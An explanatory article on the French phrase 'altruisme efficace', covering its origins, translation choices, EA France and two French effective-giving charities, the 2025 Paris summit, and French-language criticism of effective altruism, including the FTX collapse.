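# "Altruisme efficace": effective altruism in French usage and French criticism

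## What does "altruisme efficace" mean, and how did the phrase enter French?

"Altruisme efficace" (AE) is the French name for effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement whose followers use evidence and argument to look for how limited money and working time can do the most good, and try to act on what they find. Many give a share of their income to charities that seem to do an unusual amount of good per euro. Others choose a career on the same grounds, and some take well-paid jobs mainly to give away much of their pay, which the movement calls "earning to give". Their main causes are poverty and disease in poor countries, animal suffering, and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects).

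The ideas behind effective altruism are older than the name, as the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill explain in their introduction to a French handbook from Effective Altruism Geneva (2015). Members of LessWrong, an online community interested in rationality, had been debating since 2006 how to correct human biases in order to do more good. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, began its investigations in 2007. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, launched Giving What We Can at Oxford for people willing to give away a significant part of their income. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2011. The two organisations wanted a common umbrella organisation and held a vote on its name. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, which gave the movement its name in December 2011.

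Its basic method is comparison. Singer (2013), in *The why and how of effective altruism*, a TED talk that helped to spread the label, set the price of one guide dog for a blind American, about 40,000 dollars, against the 20 to 50 dollars it costs to cure someone in a poor country of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. One dog, Singer concluded, costs as much as 400 to 2,000 cures. (At those prices the lower figure ought to be 800, which hardly hurts the argument.)

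The guide-dog arithmetic only matters to someone who grants that a blind stranger abroad counts as much as a blind neighbour. The same impartiality can be extended to people not yet born. If future people matter as much as present ones, there may be vastly more of them, and what people do now can predictably affect the long run, then protecting the future may outrank anything on a list of health charities. The view that improving the far future is a key moral priority is called long-termisme in French and longtermism in English. The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits MacAskill with coining the English word in 2017, though Singer had already told a TED audience in 2013 that some effective altruists worked on the risk of extinction, with asteroids as the example. Someone can accept the guide-dog arithmetic without accepting long-termisme. The hardest premise to check is that present action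 predictably shapes the far future, since it can't be tested with trials like those used to find out whether mosquito nets work.

### Comte's noun

English borrowed "altruism" from French. The philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857), a founder of sociology, popularized *altruisme* and may have coined it, building it on the Italian *altrui*, "of others", as the opposite of *égoïsme*. He used the word for the social impulses in human nature, and he thought moral progress meant strengthening them until they governed the selfish ones. His maxim was *vivre pour autrui*, "to live for others". Comte was asking which motives should rule a person, long before anyone tried to rank charities by results.

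The older sense is still strong in French. In *Altruisme*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of philosophy, Clavien (2018) cites Comte among writers who treat readiness to feel for others and help them as an example of morality, or even a condition of it. The entry's own broad definition of altruism is a one-way gift of self ("don de soi en sens unique"). Clavien distinguishes altruism of motive, as when Josephine Baker adopted a twelfth orphan to help the child, from altruism of behaviour, as when worker bees give up reproducing for their queen. The entry mentions "altruisme efficace" in only one sentence, alongside the promotion of organ donation, and describes it as a movement that offers practical advice for optimising the impact of charitable acts.

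The noun "altruisme" is somewhat at odds with what the movement tells its recruits. In *Altruisme efficace*, an article for the Swiss magazine *Choisir*, Singer assures French readers that effective altruism demands no sacrifice and that the best outcome for everyone comes when helping others is also personally fulfilling. In the TED talk, Singer quotes a donor, Charlie Bresler, who denies being an altruist because the life he is saving is his own. Such giving can still count as a one-way gift under Clavien's definition, which covers gifts made without expecting a benefit in return "and/or" without actually getting one. A giver who becomes happier without having aimed at it therefore qualifies, though one who joins for the happiness fits less well.

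### Efficace, effectif, efficient

The movement is called *altruisme efficace* rather than *altruisme effectif* because the two adjectives differ in French, though both can be translated as "effective". *Efficace* describes something that produces the result people want from it, as in *ce vaccin est efficace* ("this vaccine works"). *Effectif* means actual or in force, as in *la réforme est effective depuis lundi* ("the reform took effect on Monday"). Clavien's "bénéfice effectif" is thus a benefit that really comes back to the giver. *Son aide a été efficace* means that the help did some good, while *son aide a été effective* means that the help really came, perhaps too late to matter. A third adjective, *efficient*, takes cost into account, so *une chaudière efficiente* is a boiler that gives a lot of heat for little gas.

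*Altruisme effectif* would therefore suggest altruism that people practise rather than profess. That name would make some sense, since Steven Pinker's blurb for the French edition of MacAskill's first book describes the movement as efforts "qui aident réellement les autres" (that really help others). But a movement that looks for the most effective charity needs an adjective with a comparative and a superlative. *Plus efficace* is everyday French, but *effectif* does not take degrees easily, and *plus effectif* sounds wrong.

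Adrien Jubert's French subtitles to Singer's talk bear this out almost line by line. Jubert translates "effective altruism" as "l'altruisme efficace", and help that is "effective and well-directed" as "efficace et bien orienté". He departs from this in two places. Singer calls Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett the most effective altruists in history, but the subtitles call them "les plus grands altruistes de l'Histoire" (the greatest altruists in history), which changes a claim about results into a more familiar kind of praise. Later, a young financier gives to "effective charities", which Jubert translates as "associations reconnues" (recognised charities). Two phrases in a seventeen-minute talk prove little about French in general.

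*Efficient* might have been the more exact choice, since the movement cares about good done per euro. The introduction to Singer's article in *Choisir* does use it, saying that helping others requires some discernment beforehand if it is to be "vraiment efficient". But French translators also use *efficace* in this sense. "Efficient Charity", an essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander, is "La charité efficace" in the Geneva handbook and "Une charité efficace" in a later translation by Guillaume Thomas. The later translation appears in a list kept by Altruisme Efficace France, the French association that promotes the movement and goes by EA France in English. In these texts, *efficace* may therefore mean either "effective" or "efficient", and readers can only tell which from the context.

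It is harder to tell whether *efficace* also has commercial overtones. Nothing in its basic sense suggests them, since doctors use the word of medicines and theologians have long used it of grace. But some of the words used alongside it do. French has no neat adjective for "cost-effective", so the Geneva translators sometimes left it in English, sometimes wrote "rapport coût/efficacité", and sometimes used "rentable", the ordinary word for a profitable business. Donors in the handbook therefore pledge 250 million dollars to the most *rentables* charities. In *Choisir*, effective altruists seek to "rentabiliser leur action" (make their action profitable). Reus (2019) gave the title *L'Industrie du bien* ("the industry of good") to a long study of "altruisme efficace" for a French journal on the animal question. The editors of *Choisir* subtitled Singer's article "Un concept pas si froid" ("not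 such a cold concept"), which suggests that readers were likely to find it cold.

It is reasonable to infer from this usage that the phrase suggests yield and management to French readers, but the French language is not the only reason. "Cost-effective" is an accountant's word in English too, and comparing a guide dog with a thousand eye operations would strike some people as cold in any language.

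### The phrase in print

French-speaking supporters used the English name before they adopted "altruisme efficace". In the 2015 handbook, the Geneva translators kept "Effective Altruism" in English throughout the running text, usually without an article, like a company name, as in "la communauté d'Effective Altruism" and "Qu'est-ce que c'est Effective Altruism ?" They called the Oxford centre the "Centre pour Effective Altruism", but on the same pages they called the movement's followers "altruistes efficaces".

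The full French name appears soon afterwards. *Effective altruism in French*, an index page on the movement's main online forum, lists a July 2016 article by Tom Adamczewski called "Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?". Altruisme Efficace France started the same year, with Singer present. In 2018 the Paris publisher Les Arènes brought out Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) as *L'altruisme efficace*, bringing the phrase into bookshops by using the movement's name instead of translating the English title.

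Debongnie, an early Belgian reader, reviewed Singer's *L'altruisme efficace* favourably in the journal *Louvain médical*. The reviewer came to Singer through Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former researcher in molecular biology who speaks for the Dalai Lama in French and whose own book presents altruism as a path to personal fulfilment. Singer's habit of testing interested Debongnie, who describes experiments on school enrolment associated with the economist Esther Duflo (called Cécile in the review), in which deworming pills and telling parents what educated people earn worked, while cash and free uniforms did not. Debongnie raises no objection to the movement and ends by asking what "we" are doing.

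As late as February 2023, EA France counted Singer's book as the only one on effective altruism available in French. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* came out in English the same year as Singer's book, but Hermann didn't publish the 264-page French edition until a decade later, on 19 November 2025. The distributor's catalogue lists it as Ricard, MacAskill and Donnelly (2025), *Faire le bien, en mieux !*, with "L'altruisme efficace" apparently as a subtitle. The author field includes all three names, but the description treats MacAskill as the sole author. Matthieu Ricard probably wrote a preface and Philippine Donnelly probably translated the book, but these are guesses because the catalogue doesn't state their roles. Ricard's name links the book to a kind of altruism that many French readers already know.

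French writers no longer need to give the English original alongside the phrase. Broi's *Effective Altruism* (2026), a French-language article in *Futuribles*, traces the movement from philanthropy to the governance of technology. It describes the movement as still little known but with a growing audience in some circles, above all the tech world.

### The translation project of 2023

Much of the movement's French vocabulary comes from articles, and EA France set out to make it more consistent. On 24 February 2023, Louise Verkin announced that the association was having 16 introductory articles, about 67,000 words in all, translated into French with a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. Professionals would translate the articles, and volunteers from the French community would review them. The association chose to pay for translation because poor translations could damage its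 reputation and hurt its outreach, especially if it moved beyond students to established institutions.

Ten candidates took a paid test. Seven were members of the Société française des traducteurs, a professional body, two were agencies, and one was an effective altruist from outside the French community with some experience of translating. Each translated 500 words of an article on expected value. Three people from EA France marked the anonymised translations, and the best two candidates got the work. One of them, an agency that charged three quarters of the independents' rate per word, turned in weak translations that took a long time to edit. EA France decided that next time it would recruit from a body with an entrance test, which the Société does not have.

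Six of the sixteen articles deal with large-scale risks. They cover AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and existential risk in general, and include a series arguing that this may be the most important century in history. There is one cause profile on global health and none on animals. Open Philanthropy ran its wider search for translators through a team that works on global catastrophic risks, so the funder's interests may have influenced the selection. EA France gave other reasons, saying it wanted good articles that filled gaps or that its courses already used. It had plenty on animals in French but little on AI or nuclear weapons. The selection therefore does not reliably show how French members rank the causes.

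Translators could also adapt the text, provided they marked each change so the original writer could see it. They changed dollars to euros in most places, replaced "the average American" with a local equivalent, gave the number of farmed animals in France instead of the United States, and added French initiatives to the foreign ones. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* records that three of the organisation's pieces were available in French by September 2023, on pandemics, existential risk and career choice.

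Two other projects with Open Philanthropy money were under way at the same time, for the 80,000 Hours career guide and for the movement's English handbook. EA France offered to coordinate them all with a master spreadsheet and a shared glossary, so that readers would not meet one English term in three French versions. The glossary was unfinished when Verkin announced it, and EA France shares it on request. Translations already in print show some of the choices that French writers had made:

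| English term | French version | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| longtermism | long-termisme | a translation by Antonin Broi, in EA France's list |
| earning to give | gagner pour donner | Effective Altruism Geneva's handbook |
| existential risks | risques existentiels | Effective Altruism Geneva's handbook |
| scope neglect (caring no more about many victims than about few) | négligence de portée | Effective Altruism Geneva's handbook |
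| cost-effective | rentable; rapport coût/efficacité | Effective Altruism Geneva's handbook |

Most of these follow the English word for word. Broi translated the title "Longtermism: An Introduction" more freely, as "Les trois hypothèses du long-termisme", so readers know from the start that the view rests on assumptions they may reject.

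## Who works under the name in France and French-speaking Switzerland?

Most of the organised activity runs through Altruisme Efficace France (EA France), which commissioned the 2023 translations. In a report on the summit it held in Paris in September 2025, EA France counted 1.6 full-time paid staff nationwide, 1,500 newsletter subscribers and 140 people active on its Slack chat. Two other organisations, Don Efficace and Mieux Donner, direct donations to charities, and there are a few student and local groups. French-speaking Switzerland has less organised activity, although the 2015 handbook came from Geneva.

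### Altruisme Efficace France

AE France is an association, the usual French legal form for a non-profit group, and dates from 2016. CEEALAR's *Our team*, the staff page of a British residence for people working on the movement's causes, lists Laura Green as a co-founder and former executive director of AE France. Giving What We Can lists another co-founder, the businessman Florent Berthet. Guillaume Vorreux has been the director in recent years. AE France's *Meetup Marseille* gives him as the contact for a gathering in a bakery café. The organisers planned to hold it mainly in English, though they expected most people there to speak French too.

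In makesense's *Altruisme Efficace France*, a page on a French job site, the association describes its purpose in very general terms, without naming a cause or using the word *efficace*. It offers to help people who want to "agir de la manière la plus bénéfique possible pour le monde" (act in the way that most benefits the world), to make it easier for them to coordinate, and to encourage them to get involved.

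EA France runs introductory courses, one-to-one conversations, social evenings and a yearly retreat. EA France's *Automnales 2026* forecast about 65 participants for the retreat of 23–25 October 2026, with talks, workshops and meetings arranged through an app. The evenings are for board games and "Hamming circles", in which a few people take turns getting help with the most important problem they face. EA France calls these "rationalist" activities, using LessWrong's vocabulary. To reach a larger audience, it brought Peter Singer to Paris for a lecture with the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a public institution for adult education. Cnam's *What ethics, actions and measurements to do the most good?* announced a panel discussion afterwards on ethics and measurement, with a health economist taking part.

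Student groups are one way into the movement. Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm, at the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective institutions in France, holds introductory meetings and develops projects that link "AE" with academic research. A student association in Geneva is open to all faculties. The University of Geneva's *Association Étudiants pour l'Altruisme Efficace (EAE)* describes the group's aim slightly differently in each language, saying that members help others with "une approche scientifique" in French and with "the available evidence" in English. Two groups are weak evidence about where members come from, but EA France says that its usual events draw more students than the summit did.

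AI clearly matters to people active in the French community, but it is hard to say how much of the association's programme concerns it, because EA France publishes no breakdown. AI risk was one of at least five subjects spread over the summit's 12 sessions. According to the feedback forms, the panel on AI safety and the introductory talk drew the most people, though only 73 people filled in a form. Mieux Donner found that people active in the community donate mostly to small animal welfare organisations or to AI organisations in France.

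### The Paris summit of 2025

EA France held the summit on 13 September 2025 in central Paris, entirely in French. According to the announcement, *EA Summit*, it required no prior knowledge and was open to students, people near the end of their careers and anyone curious. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the summit as part of an international series. It had 217 participants and 20 speakers, and was the largest in the series up to then.

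The sessions covered topics including global health, climate change, animal welfare, AI and nuclear weapons. Only the overview talks mentioned pandemics, because the organisers could not find a speaker on the subject who understood the movement's principles well. At midday 15 organisations had tables at a "projects fair". Most sessions drew between 40 and 80 people.

EA France meant the day to be introductory, and it partly succeeded. The staff had never met about half of the participants, but 89% claimed at least some familiarity with effective altruism when they signed up, and 41% said they knew it really well. The organisers think many people overrate their own understanding. Participants were older than usual. Only 3.9% called themselves students, and 13% of those who gave feedback were over 45. About 63% were male and, by the organisers' estimate, at least 90% were white, roughly as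 at their other events.

The summit cost about €40,000. Tickets had a default price of €20, which people could lower or waive, and sales brought in €3,978, a tenth of the cost. Other funding had to cover the remaining €166 or so per participant. Paid work took about 478 hours instead of the planned 400. The organisers spent €456 on LinkedIn and Instagram advertisements, which sent hundreds of visitors to the event's web page, but no applicant mentioned hearing about the summit that way. About 23% of those who signed up did not come, and people who had paid nothing were no more likely to miss it than those who had paid.

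The participants who gave feedback rated their satisfaction at 6.1 out of 7 on average, but they were only about a third of the total and probably the keener ones. The effects EA France could count were small. Website traffic rose sharply and then fell back, the newsletter gained a handful more subscribers than usual, and applications for the national retreat six weeks later dipped slightly, perhaps because the two events were too close together. The organisers suspect that most of the value lies in strengthening the "EA brand", which they admit is very hard to track, and they conclude that cost-effectiveness is "difficult to calculate". This is an awkward admission for a movement that ranks charities by results per euro, and the organisers deserve credit for making it.

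They would include more on what effective altruism has already achieved, because one participant found the day too theoretical and others could not see how an organisation would change its work to become more effective. They found that the "speed meetings", short conversations led by mentors, were too rigid and drew few people. They would also give exhibitors firmer advice on how to prepare.

The next Paris summit is planned for 5 December 2026. Its announcement, also called *EA Summit*, focuses on people more than subjects. Members will explain how they chose a career or a cause, then stay to answer questions. The announcement tells newcomers that "scepticism is fine" and that they won't leave with all the answers. The organisers have also dropped the all-French format. Each session will be in French or English, with subtitles for the opening and closing, and one aim is to let French-speaking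 and English-speaking members meet.

### Two organisations for donors

Don Efficace ("effective gift") came first. In May 2023 it was looking for an executive director, at about €45,000 a year, to develop a fundraising strategy. It wanted to let French donors support programmes against disease and poverty that independent evaluators judged highly effective, and to add climate change and animal welfare later. Private donors and Giving What We Can covered its running costs. The job notice mentions a board of internationally recognised experts but doesn't name them or any founder. The organisation's legal form is also unclear. Makesense's *Don Efficace* lists it as a non-profit association, while Idealist's *Don Efficace* lists it as an endowment fund, a separate kind of body in French law that collects gifts and spends them on a cause of public interest.

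Mieux Donner ("give better") followed in 2024. Jennifer Stretton, a mountain guide who lives an hour from Geneva, and Romain Barbe, an engineer, founded it after a training programme for new charities run by Ambitious Impact, a London organisation that also uses the name Charity Entrepreneurship. The seed grant was 95,000 dollars, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Mieux Donner*. Barbe came to the project through EA France. According to the forum profile *Romain Barbe*, he discovered effective altruism in 2023 through the 80,000 Hours book, then managed the French translation of that organisation's guide as a volunteer.

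Don Efficace was barely established in France when Mieux Donner started, but Mieux Donner said the two do different jobs. Don Efficace does research. It looks for effective charities whose donors can claim French tax relief, and planned to help charities elsewhere in Europe obtain it. Mieux Donner does marketing, and promotes the charities it thinks best whether or not donors can claim tax relief. Its founders also thought France was a promising market because it had many millionaires and hardly anyone was competing for the relevant Google searches. They added that the French speak English less well than their northern neighbours and so rarely come across these ideas.

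French residents can take 66% of a gift off their tax bill, on gifts of up to 20% of taxable income, but only if the charity is registered in France or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. A €100 gift to such a charity costs the donor €34, while the same gift to a charity outside the scheme costs the full €100. The outside charity therefore has to do almost three times as much good with each euro it receives to match the good done per euro the donor spends. When Mieux Donner started, the only charity on its list that qualified was the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and has a French office.

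Losing the deduction should not put many donors off by the movement's own reasoning, since it often claims that charities differ by much more than three to one, but other people may see it differently. In a 2025 survey by Don en Confiance, a French body that accredits charities, 84% of respondents knew about the deduction, and 62% of those said it encouraged them to give. Half of donors said they would give less, or less often, if the rate fell from 66% to 50%. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but losing the whole deduction is a much bigger change than the one in the question. After a year of working around the rules, mainly by raising money for the few charities that qualify, Mieux Donner no longer regarded the rules as a major barrier to growth.

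The first year's results, which Mieux Donner published in July 2025, were far below its hopes and just above its minimum:

| | Ambitious goal | Minimum goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | €1,000,000 | €150,000 | €175,823 |
| Individual donors | 700 | 150 | about 200 |
| Extra donations per euro spent | 4.07 | 1 | 1.99 |

The last row depends on Mieux Donner's uncertain estimate that 64% of the money would not have been given without its work. If the true share were about 32%, the extra donations would only have equalled the organisation's spending. A reader on the movement's forum thought 64% very high, because Giving What We Can had suggested about 20% for pledges. Mieux Donner replied that pledges differ from donations, and that its Spanish counterpart assumes an even higher share for donations, but that figure is also a fundraiser's own estimate. The ratio also looks better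 because Stretton first took a reduced salary and then, from March 2025, worked unpaid.

Mieux Donner blames the shortfall on targets borrowed from other countries. It now says that Germany and the Netherlands have stronger habits of charitable giving and more sympathy for effective altruism. At its launch, it had argued that France raises more from private donors than other major European countries do. Both claims could be true, since France's total could be large because of its population, but the launch claim was a poorer guide to how much a new organisation would collect.

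Later figures are scarce. In March 2026 Mieux Donner was recruiting for two positions, so it had the money to grow. Against Malaria Foundation's *Mieux Donner* lists a running total of €71,044, enough for 36,354 nets. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) counts more than 70 effective giving organisations worldwide, but the table of donations behind that overview is private. Don Efficace's job notice and public profiles give no figure for money raised.

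### The Swiss detour

Mieux Donner had expected to raise a lot in French-speaking Switzerland. Its model was Effektiv Spenden, a similar German organisation, which raised €350,000 in its first year in Germany and €1.2 million in its first year in Switzerland. In 2021, 48% of Effektiv Spenden's donations came from Switzerland. French speakers make up 22% of the Swiss population, and Geneva has one of the world's highest concentrations of millionaires. Effektiv Spenden also lent Mieux Donner its donation platform so that Swiss residents could deduct gifts to every charity on the list.

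A year later, after some outreach and one event, Mieux Donner reported "barely any donations from Switzerland" and said it had no natural traction there. One event is a weak test, but the tax obstacle was gone and the region is wealthy, so it most likely lacked people who already knew the ideas or the organisation. The French results fit this explanation. Most of the money came from people outside the active community, but many of them had read Singer years before or come across effective altruism without joining anything.

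### Keeping or dropping "efficace"

Neither organisation explains its name. Don Efficace cites three foreign models: Effektiv Spenden, Ayuda Efectiva in Spain and Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands. Each has the word for "effective" in its own language in its name, and Don Efficace may have followed that pattern.

Mieux Donner's founders at first considered leaving any link with effective altruism off their website, after a few conversations had worried them. They later made the link more visible and met "very little pushback", mostly, they think, because few people in France have heard of the movement. They don't connect this early hesitation with their choice of name, and they do use the adjective "efficace", promising donors "les associations les plus efficaces". They tested several headlines for their home page on paid volunteers, and the winning one invited readers to make "impact"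 central to their giving.

The lack of pushback is some evidence about French attitudes, but it comes from people who were already looking at a charity website, and anyone who disliked what they saw could leave without commenting. At the big French charity fairs, the founders met more ignorance than hostility. Nobody there had heard of GiveWell, and most people did not know the idea of cost-effectiveness.

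## What do critics writing in French object to, and what did the FTX collapse change?

In August 2019 the French journal *Les Cahiers antispécistes* devoted an issue of more than 200 pages to effective altruism. Reus, who wrote it, discussed the complaints that critics would repeat after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022: that the movement is utilitarian, trusts numbers too much and depends on the very rich.

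Reus nevertheless declines to argue for or against the movement. She describes her book as an attempt to answer "Qu'est-ce que c'est ?" (what is it?), because readers can accept some parts of effective altruism and reject others. Her title, *L'Industrie du bien*, is also less hostile than it sounds. *Industrie* once meant skill at doing something, and Reus says she intended that sense as well as the modern one of large-scale organised activity. She does advise readers not to learn about the movement only from its proponents, which she compares to learning about a product only from its manufacturer.

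### Words that signal rigour

Reus thinks effective altruists live in a "maison de mots" (house of words), a shared vocabulary by which a group recognises its members. Their terms include marginal utility, opportunity cost and diminishing returns. She finds these mostly in general advice about making decisions, and seldom in calculations for a particular programme. The terms have real meanings, but she suspects effective altruists often use them to sound rigorous.

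One example is the long-tailed distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. Effective altruists use it to explain why the choice of charity matters so much. Reus asks what it adds. If researchers have measured the options, as with deworming and school attendance in Kenya, the measurements are enough. The difference may also be obvious without them, as between opening a hospital where there is none and opening one where there are plenty. And if the claim covers every imaginable altruistic act, nobody knows the distribution.

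This is mostly fair, but even before anyone has measured anything, the long tail can help a donor decide how much to spend on research. Research would waste money if all charities did about equally well, but it can repay its cost many times over if a few do far better than the rest. Measurements of some health programmes can support the inference that results vary this much among other health programmes, but not among efforts to prevent wars, where Reus's objection still holds.

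Reus makes a similar point about randomised trials, which assign people by chance to receive a programme or not and compare the two groups. These trials suit GiveWell's health programmes but not work on the far future, which was already a leading theme of the movement by 2019. She says effective altruists mention the trials abnormally often, as if to show that philanthropy had become an experimental science. This is an impression, since she gives no count. She also reports, against her own point, that GiveWell announced in February 2019 that it would rely more on its staff's judgement and consider work on government policy.

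Reus is also cautious about the three questions the movement uses to choose a cause: how important, how solvable and how neglected a problem is. She says nobody can put figures on the answers and add them up. The figures can be multiplied instead, if importance is defined as the good done by solving 1% of the problem, solvability as the percentage solved when resources rise by 1%, and neglectedness as the percentage by which one more euro raises those resources. The product is the good done per euro. Putting figures on the answers is still difficult in practice, because for many causes at least one of the three is a guess.

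### Is good a single substance?

The formula assumes that "good done" is a quantity. Reus examines this through an analogy from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who compares doing good to mining gold. Gold is concentrated in a few places, so where people dig matters a great deal. A rich deposit stands for an important problem, and easy digging stands for a solvable one. Where many others are already mining, the easy gold is gone and each further euro brings up less.

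For the analogy to work, Reus argues, good must be like gold, uniform and measurable. She thinks only utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most well-being overall, makes it so. Even then, donors can't check how much happiness they caused, unlike investors, who can check their profits. "L'hédomètre n'existe pas" (there is no pleasure-meter), she writes, so evaluators count something observable, such as years of life gained. She concludes that the movement rests on utilitarian ethics "et sur aucune autre" (and on no other).

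Reus also cites a 2017 survey that asked people in the movement's networks for their ethical position, without defining the options:

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian consequentialism | 52.8% |
| Other consequentialism (only results matter, but well-being may not be the only good) | 12.6% |
| Virtue ethics | 5.2% |
| Deontology (some duties hold whatever the results) | 3.9% |
| No opinion, or unfamiliar with the terms | 25.5% |

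About 71% of those who chose a position were utilitarians, but the others can also look for the most effective ways to do good. A consequentialist who values equality as well as well-being can rank charities if they can say how much equality they would trade for well-being. Someone who believes in strict duties can rule out forbidden acts and then look for the most good among the rest. And nobody needs a full theory of the good to compare a guide dog with trachoma cures, since both concern sight.

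"On no other" is therefore too strong as a claim about what followers must believe. Reus herself grants that people who reject utilitarianism can find some of the movement's recommendations sound. The phrase is more accurate about the movement's larger ambition, because comparing mosquito nets with campaigns for hens and work against human extinction requires a common measure, which utilitarianism provides more readily than rival theories.

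She also argues that the priority given to the far future requires the "total view", which counts happy people who will exist only if we bring them about. The alternative view counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Her claim is slightly overstated, because extinction in this century would kill people alive today, which is reason enough to prevent it on either view. But the larger claims of long-termisme depend heavily on people who might never be born.

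Critics often complain that utilitarian calculation neglects justice. The online journal *L'Amorce* carries a reply by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, translated into French by François Jaquet. Chappell was reviewing *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, an English-language essay collection on animal advocacy, not answering French critics or discussing FTX. Lori Gruen, a contributor, quotes MacAskill as saying that the effective altruism community is unlikely to focus on righting injustices when something else would do more good overall. Gruen takes this as an admission that the movement can't condemn injustice. Chappell answers that people can think injustice is bad without giving it priority over everything else. His reply is logically sound, but it doesn't settle how much weight injustice should have.

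Chappell has less to say to Alice Crary, another contributor, whose *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) had already attacked the movement in a British journal. In the collection, Crary argues that a detached standpoint deprives people of what they need to recognise what matters morally, and that seeing value takes a developed sensibility. Better numbers would not answer this objection. Chappell jokes in reply that such a sensibility would presumably reveal that effective altruists should give their money to Crary's friends.

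### Service to the rich

Reus traces many of effective altruism's habits to philanthrocapitalism, the American philanthropy of the very rich that has borrowed methods from business and finance since the 1980s. Philanthrocapitalist donors were already talking about returns on charitable investment when effective altruism began. The movement also adopted from it the central role of grant-making, in which a few organisations choose the causes and the criteria, then find or create other organisations to do the work.

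She notices one important break between philanthrocapitalism and effective altruism. Paul Brest, who ran the Hewlett Foundation when it adopted these methods, thought they helped donors reach their own goals. Effective altruists question the goals too, so they would argue with a billionaire who wanted to build an opera house, whereas a philanthrocapitalist would help. Challenging donors in this way doesn't obviously serve the rich, although the movement still needs to persuade some of them.

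The movement's politics are harder to classify. In a 2018 survey that Reus cites, 71% of the effective altruists who gave a political position were on the left or centre-left, and about 3% were on the right or centre-right. Yet she sees nothing in the movement's work that challenges the market economy. Critics complain that the movement treats symptoms and ignores causes. Effective altruists reply that they too support structural change, such as letting more workers move from poor countries to rich ones. Reus observes that this cause received little money and that free-market economists also favour it, so it won't reassure anyone who distrusts free markets.

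Rich donors were already being criticised in French for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The online review La Vie des idées (2017) interviewed the sociologist Linsey McGoey about the Gates Foundation and "so-called" philanthrocapitalists. In the same review, Sellen (2021), in *La philanthropie relèvera-t-elle le défi de la critique ?*, discusses a book by Vincent Edin on the abuses of philanthropy. Sellen recalls a quip by the Marxist Paul Lafargue: "Voler en grand et restituer en petit, c'est la philanthropie" (philanthropy is stealing on a large scale and giving back on a small one). But Sellen sees such criticism as a chance to reinvent private giving.

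Chappell responds to a version of this charge from a contributor who thinks the movement overvalues billionaires and financiers and undervalues grassroots activists. He asks whether the billionaires and financiers might do more good. He compares the critics to the candlemakers who petition against unfair competition from the sun in a satire by the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. He thinks the critics list what activists lose when donors give elsewhere but never compare it with what the animals gain.

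Chappell does credit one chapter with a serious practical point, that campaigns for cage-free eggs in India may lead shoppers to prefer them to caged eggs, even though both come from factory farms and hens fare far better on traditional farms. He is less convincing when he says that these are just the attacks one would expect if effective altruists were right, because he also suspects that the contributors would have written the same things if the movement's money had been badly spent. If so, the attacks are no evidence either way.

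### The collapse of FTX

On 1 November 2022 FTX was worth 32 billion dollars. Ten days later it filed for bankruptcy, owing about 8 billion, according to MercatorNet's *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?* Hoffower (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* that Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had used customers' money to cover the company's losses. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went into trading on that advice, and later worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism before starting FTX. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

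Lafargue's quip fits this case almost literally. FTX's charitable funds had given away 140 million dollars by October 2022, according to the American magazine *Worth*. The company owed about 57 times that amount.

Very little French-language comment was available. Searches for articles in *Le Monde*, *Philosophie magazine* and The Conversation that connected FTX with effective altruism found none, though French papers may well have published some. The one clear example is a headline on the French pages of CoinDesk, an American cryptocurrency site, which accuses Bankman-Fried of "altruisme inefficace" at its height. The proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions appears below the headline. This is foreign criticism published in French, and neither the headline nor the proverb gives evidence for the charge.

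The proverb assumes that Bankman-Fried meant well, so it is closer to the charge that the ideas led to the fraud than to the charge that they gave it cover. The first charge appeared early in English; Beaty and Gamboa of the Associated Press reported it in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (2022).

Effective altruism's ideas could plausibly encourage recklessness. A second million euros does much less for its owner than the first, so most people won't risk everything to double their money. But a second million spent on mosquito nets may save nearly as many lives as the first, so someone earning to give has a reason to take bigger gambles. If someone repeatedly bets their whole fortune with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it, each round raises the average result by 2%, but the chance that any money is left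 after ten rounds is only about one in 840.

That explains gambling, but taking customers' deposits requires the further belief that a good enough end excuses theft. Evan Hubinger, a follower of the movement quoted in Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist*, wrote that fraud is not something "we ever support", and MacAskill condemned what Bankman-Fried had done. Utilitarianism has no absolute ban on fraud, so a strict utilitarian can condemn it only for its consequences. In this case, the harm to customers and charities was enough to condemn it. One fraudster is also weak evidence about a doctrine that thousands of other people hold without stealing.

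The charge that the ideas gave the fraud cover could be true even if Bankman-Fried never believed in them. He once told a Vox reporter that he "had to be" good at talking about ethics, as *Philosophy Now* recalled. For the *Washington Post*, Tiku (2022) wrote *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*. There is better evidence for this charge:

- The career advisers at 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as a good example, according to a page on the movement's own forum.
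- In May 2022 MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated 24 billion dollars and intended to give away essentially all of it, as quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized* (2022).
- *Time* reported that people had repeatedly warned the movement's leaders about him from 2018, according to CoinDesk.

*Worth* finds no evidence that anyone in the movement knew of the fraud. That is compatible with the warnings, since leaders can ignore doubts about a donor's conduct without knowing that customers' money is missing. Ignoring such doubts is still an embarrassing failure for people who urge others to check charities carefully.

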